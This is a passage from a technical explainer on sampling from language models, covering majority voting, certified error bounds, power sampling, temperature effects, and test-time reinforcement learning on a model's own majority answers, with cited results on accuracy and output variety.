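The experiment measured only the correlation that comes from differences between prompts. This work doesn't measure how strongly shared beginnings correlate the answers to a single prompt, and the theory doesn't cover cases where each sample influences the next.

### A certified mode can be a wrong answer

If the correct answer to the word problem were 15, CITE would still certify 12, because 12 is the mode. Li and Long therefore argue that no amount of agreement between samples can certify accuracy. In nine runs per problem on MATH-500, a wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For both models, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems.

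Certifying accuracy requires questions with known answers. It also has a problem similar to repeated checking, because developers try many settings and report the best one. Li and Long compared 25 settings of GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K, with different prompts, temperatures and numbers of votes. They repeatedly picked the best setting on 150 questions and calculated an ordinary 95% upper limit for its error rate. The error rate on the remaining questions was above that limit 22.5% of the time.

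Their own bound allows for both the choice of setting and repeated checks. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each setting a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. After *n* questions with known answers, the bound is

kl(observed error ‖ true error) ≤ [ln(1/w) + ln(2√n × n(n + 1)/ε)] / n

where kl is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. With probability at least 1 − ε, the bound holds for every setting and every *n* at once.

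For example, Li and Long chose among votes of one, three, five and nine samples with GPT-4.1 mini, giving each a weight of 1/4. On 659 questions, half of the benchmark, the vote of five did best, with an error rate of 3.9%. The right-hand side is then 0.032 at ε = 0.05, so the true error rate is at most 10.9%. The vote's error rate on the other half was also 3.9%. Tight bounds require many more questions, about 4,100 to certify a true error rate of 2% to within a factor of two with four settings. The bound applies to the average over questions of the same kind, so it doesn't show which of the model's certified modes are wrong.

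## Making the model's typical answer closer to its most probable one

Voting over many samples takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to change the answer distribution so that a single run returns the mode more often. Researchers call this sharpening. It shifts probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones.

In the word problem, whose correct answer is 12, one could square the probability of every answer and divide by the sum of the squares. The answer 12 would then have probability

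0.40² / (0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 20 × 0.01²) = 0.16 / 0.247 = 0.65

A single run would return 12 about 65% of the time instead of 40%. The probability of the runner-up, 15, would stay at about 25%, and the combined probability of the twenty stray answers would fall from 20% to less than 1%. By the normal approximation, a vote would need about 13 samples instead of 76 to find the mode 95% of the time.

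Squaring the answer probabilities never changes which answer is the most probable, so it can't correct a wrong mode. With the fourth power, 12 would have a probability of 0.85 and 15 only 0.13. If 15 were the correct answer, the accuracy of a single run would fall by about half.

### Sharpening answers, texts or tokens

A program that can't compute the answer probabilities has to sharpen tokens or complete texts instead, and this can change the mode. The table shows this for the earlier two-step model, in which Y is the most probable answer:

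| Answer | Original | Answers squared | Whole texts squared | Tokens squared (temperature 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Y | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Z | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| W | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Squaring the probability of each whole text favors W, as the earlier probability-weighted vote did, because Y's probability is split between two texts. Lowering the token temperature favors X instead.

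Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that a low temperature and the power distribution, which raises whole-text probabilities to a power α, are different in general. The weight that each gives to a possible next token depends on all the texts that continue from it:

Low temperature: (Σ p(text))^α

Power distribution: Σ p(text)^α

With α = 4, sampling at a low temperature picks A as the first step 84% of the time, because A has the higher total probability. The power distribution makes B slightly more likely than A, because B leads to the most probable single text. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution therefore suits reasoning, where a likely-looking step can lead only to weak continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a toy model that is more likely to start by guessing than by planning, but usually reaches the correct answer if it plans.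 Sampling from the power distribution makes this model plan, while a low temperature makes it guess.

### Power sampling

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities:

1. The program samples a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
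2. It picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it.
3. It keeps either the new version or the old one, with a bias towards the more probable.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then adds another block, up to a total of 3,072 tokens.

The probability of accepting the new version is

min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version when the program holds the old one. Suppose α = 2 and the program rewrites the whole text by ordinary sampling. The formula then reduces to p(new)/p(old). A move from "A, then X" (0.24) to "B, then W" (0.28) always succeeds, and the reverse move succeeds 86% of the time.

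Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared single responses with those of models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
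| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, which added 14.1 points on average. Power sampling added another 6.6. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary run on MATH500. A majority vote over nine runs would generate about as many, but their main comparison doesn't include one. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reduces the computation by rewriting mainly where the next token is uncertain.

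The power distribution may not explain these gains. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that existing samplers don't reach it with a realistic amount of computation. One method keeps 64 partial texts and gives each a weight, but within 64 tokens the weights were so unequal that only about eight texts still counted. A simpler method that periodically keeps the most probable partial texts and copies them achieved most of the gains. The researchers then trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely. Its improvement over low-temperature sampling was noisy and depended on the model and task.

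On harder problems, power sampling can also produce the faults seen in a model's most probable sequences. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of 90 AIME problems with power sampling, the same as with ordinary sampling and slightly less than with greedy decoding (11.1%). The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

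### Voting over sharpened texts

The switch from Y to W also happens in practice. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) replaced the eight ordinary samples in a vote with eight power samples at α = 4. The vote's accuracy fell in seven of nine model-benchmark pairs, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

In one setting analyzed in detail, power sampling raised the total probability of correct texts, so a single run was right more often. But the most probable wrong answer gained even more probability, which reduced the correct answer's lead over it.

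The same α also has very different effects on different questions. For α close to 1, the KL divergence between the sharpened and original distributions is about

(α − 1)² / 2 × the variance of log p(text)

If the texts for one question vary widely in probability, sharpening can concentrate nearly all the weight on a few of them. Yang, Sun and Ma therefore weight each sampled text by its rank among the samples for the same question, and limit the extra weight for the highest ranks. With this change, a weighted vote did better than ordinary multi-sample methods.

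### How temperature affects single answers and votes

A low temperature is usually better for a single answer, but a vote can benefit from a higher one. At temperature 0, all the votes are normally the same, so voting adds nothing. Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single answers less accurate but made votes with enough samples more accurate, often with a peak near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), even votes of three and five improved as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.

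*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that temperature rarely changes which answer wins a vote. Temperature can still shift a benchmark's accuracy by a few points by changing the winner on nearly tied questions.

Since the best temperature is unknown in advance, Li and colleagues adjust it during sampling. Their program lowers the temperature by 0.1 when the top two answers have similar vote shares and raises it by 0.1 when the top answer is far ahead. With 40 samples, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH from 36.5% to 38.7%, averaged over ten starting temperatures. The best accuracy among those temperatures barely changed, from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the method mainly helps when the starting temperature is poorly chosen. Because it pools votes from different temperatures, the most common answer estimates the mode of a mixture of the model's distributions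 at those temperatures.

Temperature affects rare successes more than average accuracy. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 responses per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Average accuracy was nearly the same across temperatures, but some hard questions were solved only at certain ones. In one example, the model found the answer in two of 1,024 runs at 0.7 and in none at 0.9, a difference that could easily be chance on its own. Stronger evidence is that, excluding lucky guesses, 13,312 runs at a single temperature solved no additional problems, while spreading runs across temperatures did. A majority vote would still miss correct answers this rare.

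### Training a model on its own majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, changes the model's weights instead of its sampling. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply it to test questions without using their correct answers:

1. The model generates 64 responses to a question.
2. The program takes the most frequent answer as the label.
3. It selects 32 of the responses and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the others.
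4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

The program repeats this over the whole benchmark, 10 times for MATH-500 and 80 times for the much smaller AIME 2024, and takes a new vote each time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and five other models gained only 1 to 5 points.

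The method can give useful rewards even when the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most responses were wrong in different ways and correctly received a 0. Zuo and colleagues call correct rewards from a wrong label "lucky hits". A high share of correct rewards can still be misleading, because when the label is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is wrong and any correct response gets a 0.

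### Why the training favors the mode

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan studied a version of this training that penalizes the model for moving away from its original distribution. It maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The best solution multiplies the probability of every text that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything to add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting. If the majority answer originally had probability *p*, its new probability is

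p × e^(1/β) / [1 + p × (e^(1/β) − 1)]

Suppose β is about 0.91, so that e^(1/β) is 3. In the word problem, the probability of 12 rises from 0.40 to 0.67, and that of 15 falls from 0.25 to 0.14. Certifying 12 would then take about 23 samples instead of 1,800, according to Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's formula for their stopping rule. Repeating the step from each new model would raise the probability of 12 to 0.86 and then 0.95, whether or not 12 was correct.

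They also propose rewarding low entropy in the final answers. For β above 1, the best solution under this reward raises each answer's probability to the power β/(β − 1), so β = 2 gives exactly the squaring in the first example. This solution doesn't change the relative probabilities of the texts that lead to each answer, so in the two-step model it would favor Y rather than W.

In experiments on MATH-500 with a limit of 100 samples, training with a related reward for a clear lead over the runner-up reduced the average number of samples from 74.9 to 67.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 86.5 to 61.2 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Tilting alone can't explain the whole effect, because it would leave each question's mode unchanged, but the accuracy of a 100-sample vote with the larger model rose from 62.2% to 85.6%.

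One possible reason is that the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can improve its answers to another. Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on one benchmark also improved on others. Another possible reason is that the model learns to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

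### When training reinforces the wrong answer

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training labels that are wrong because the mode is wrong from those that are wrong because a vote over too few responses missed a correct mode. Sampling more responses per question fixes only the second problem. The paper's method changes the model less when the vote is close, but it can't detect a wrong mode that leads by a large margin.

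*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual questions through training with three small models. Overall, 44.5% of the questions were solvable from the start and stayed solvable. The models became less accurate on 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7%, though these two figures aren't quite comparable because "learned" refers to questions the models could not solve at all before.

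The damage varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B became less accurate on 53.8% of the questions, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the average did not reveal these losses. On the questions that Llama ended up getting wrong or answering less accurately, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training.

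Lin and colleagues try to prevent this by reducing rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, giving small rewards to common minority answers, and skipping some updates on questions that seem stuck. These changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 24.1%, compared with 15.6% for ordinary TTRL.

Training doesn't always settle on the original mode. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, describe the start of training as a race between the leading answers. If the runner-up happens to win a few early votes, the rewards make it more probable, which helps it win later votes. In a simplified model with separate scores for each answer, the runner-up's chance of winning the race is approximately

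Φ(−g / (s√η))

where *g* is the mode's initial lead in log-probability, η is the size of each training step and *s* measures the noise in the votes. Smaller steps favor the original mode because the noise averages out over more votes. In a real network, a change to one answer also affects the others, which can shift the race toward either leader.

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on multiple-choice questions with three models. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they continued to train for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

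Longer training can also make the model worse overall. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training on agreement at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but that models could later learn to be consistent instead of correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every tested method that relied on the model's own signals eventually collapsed, regardless of the settings.

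Better labels may delay or prevent this. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check responses, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model read each other's reasoning and revise their answers before the vote. Training Llama 8B to prefer responses that agreed with the final majority raised its single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 57.9% to 77.4%, while training it only to imitate those responses lowered accuracy to 42.1%. The debate has no outside check, so the copies can still agree on a wrong answer.

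### What models lose in variety

Sharpening is harmful when a user wants the whole distribution. In the earlier example of a simulated population, squaring the probabilities raises the share of tea drinkers from 60% to 69% and lowers the share of coffee drinkers from 40% to 31%.

Ordinary training on human preferences can have a similar effect. In their paper on a prompting method called verbalized sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same joke about coffee. They attribute such repetition partly to the people who rate responses for training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text even when a less typical response is equally good. If so, even a perfect training algorithm would learn this preference.

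Talwar and colleagues show that rewarding texts in proportion to their log-probability, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, leads to the power distribution. To see how strong the effect could be, suppose raters' preference for familiar text acts like such a reward, with α = 4. A model that originally told one joke 19% of the time and nine others 9% of the time each would then tell the first one 69% of the time.

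Raising the temperature doesn't reliably restore the lost variety. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used six models to simulate people answering surveys. Temperature clearly changed the spread of answers for three models but had almost no effect on the other three. More reasoning also narrowed the answers in both models where this was tested, similar to Althoubi's finding that more reasoning made wrong answers more alike.

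Verbalized sampling asks the model to write several responses with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues report that this produces more varied output than asking for one response at a time, without further training. But the model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each response in separate runs.
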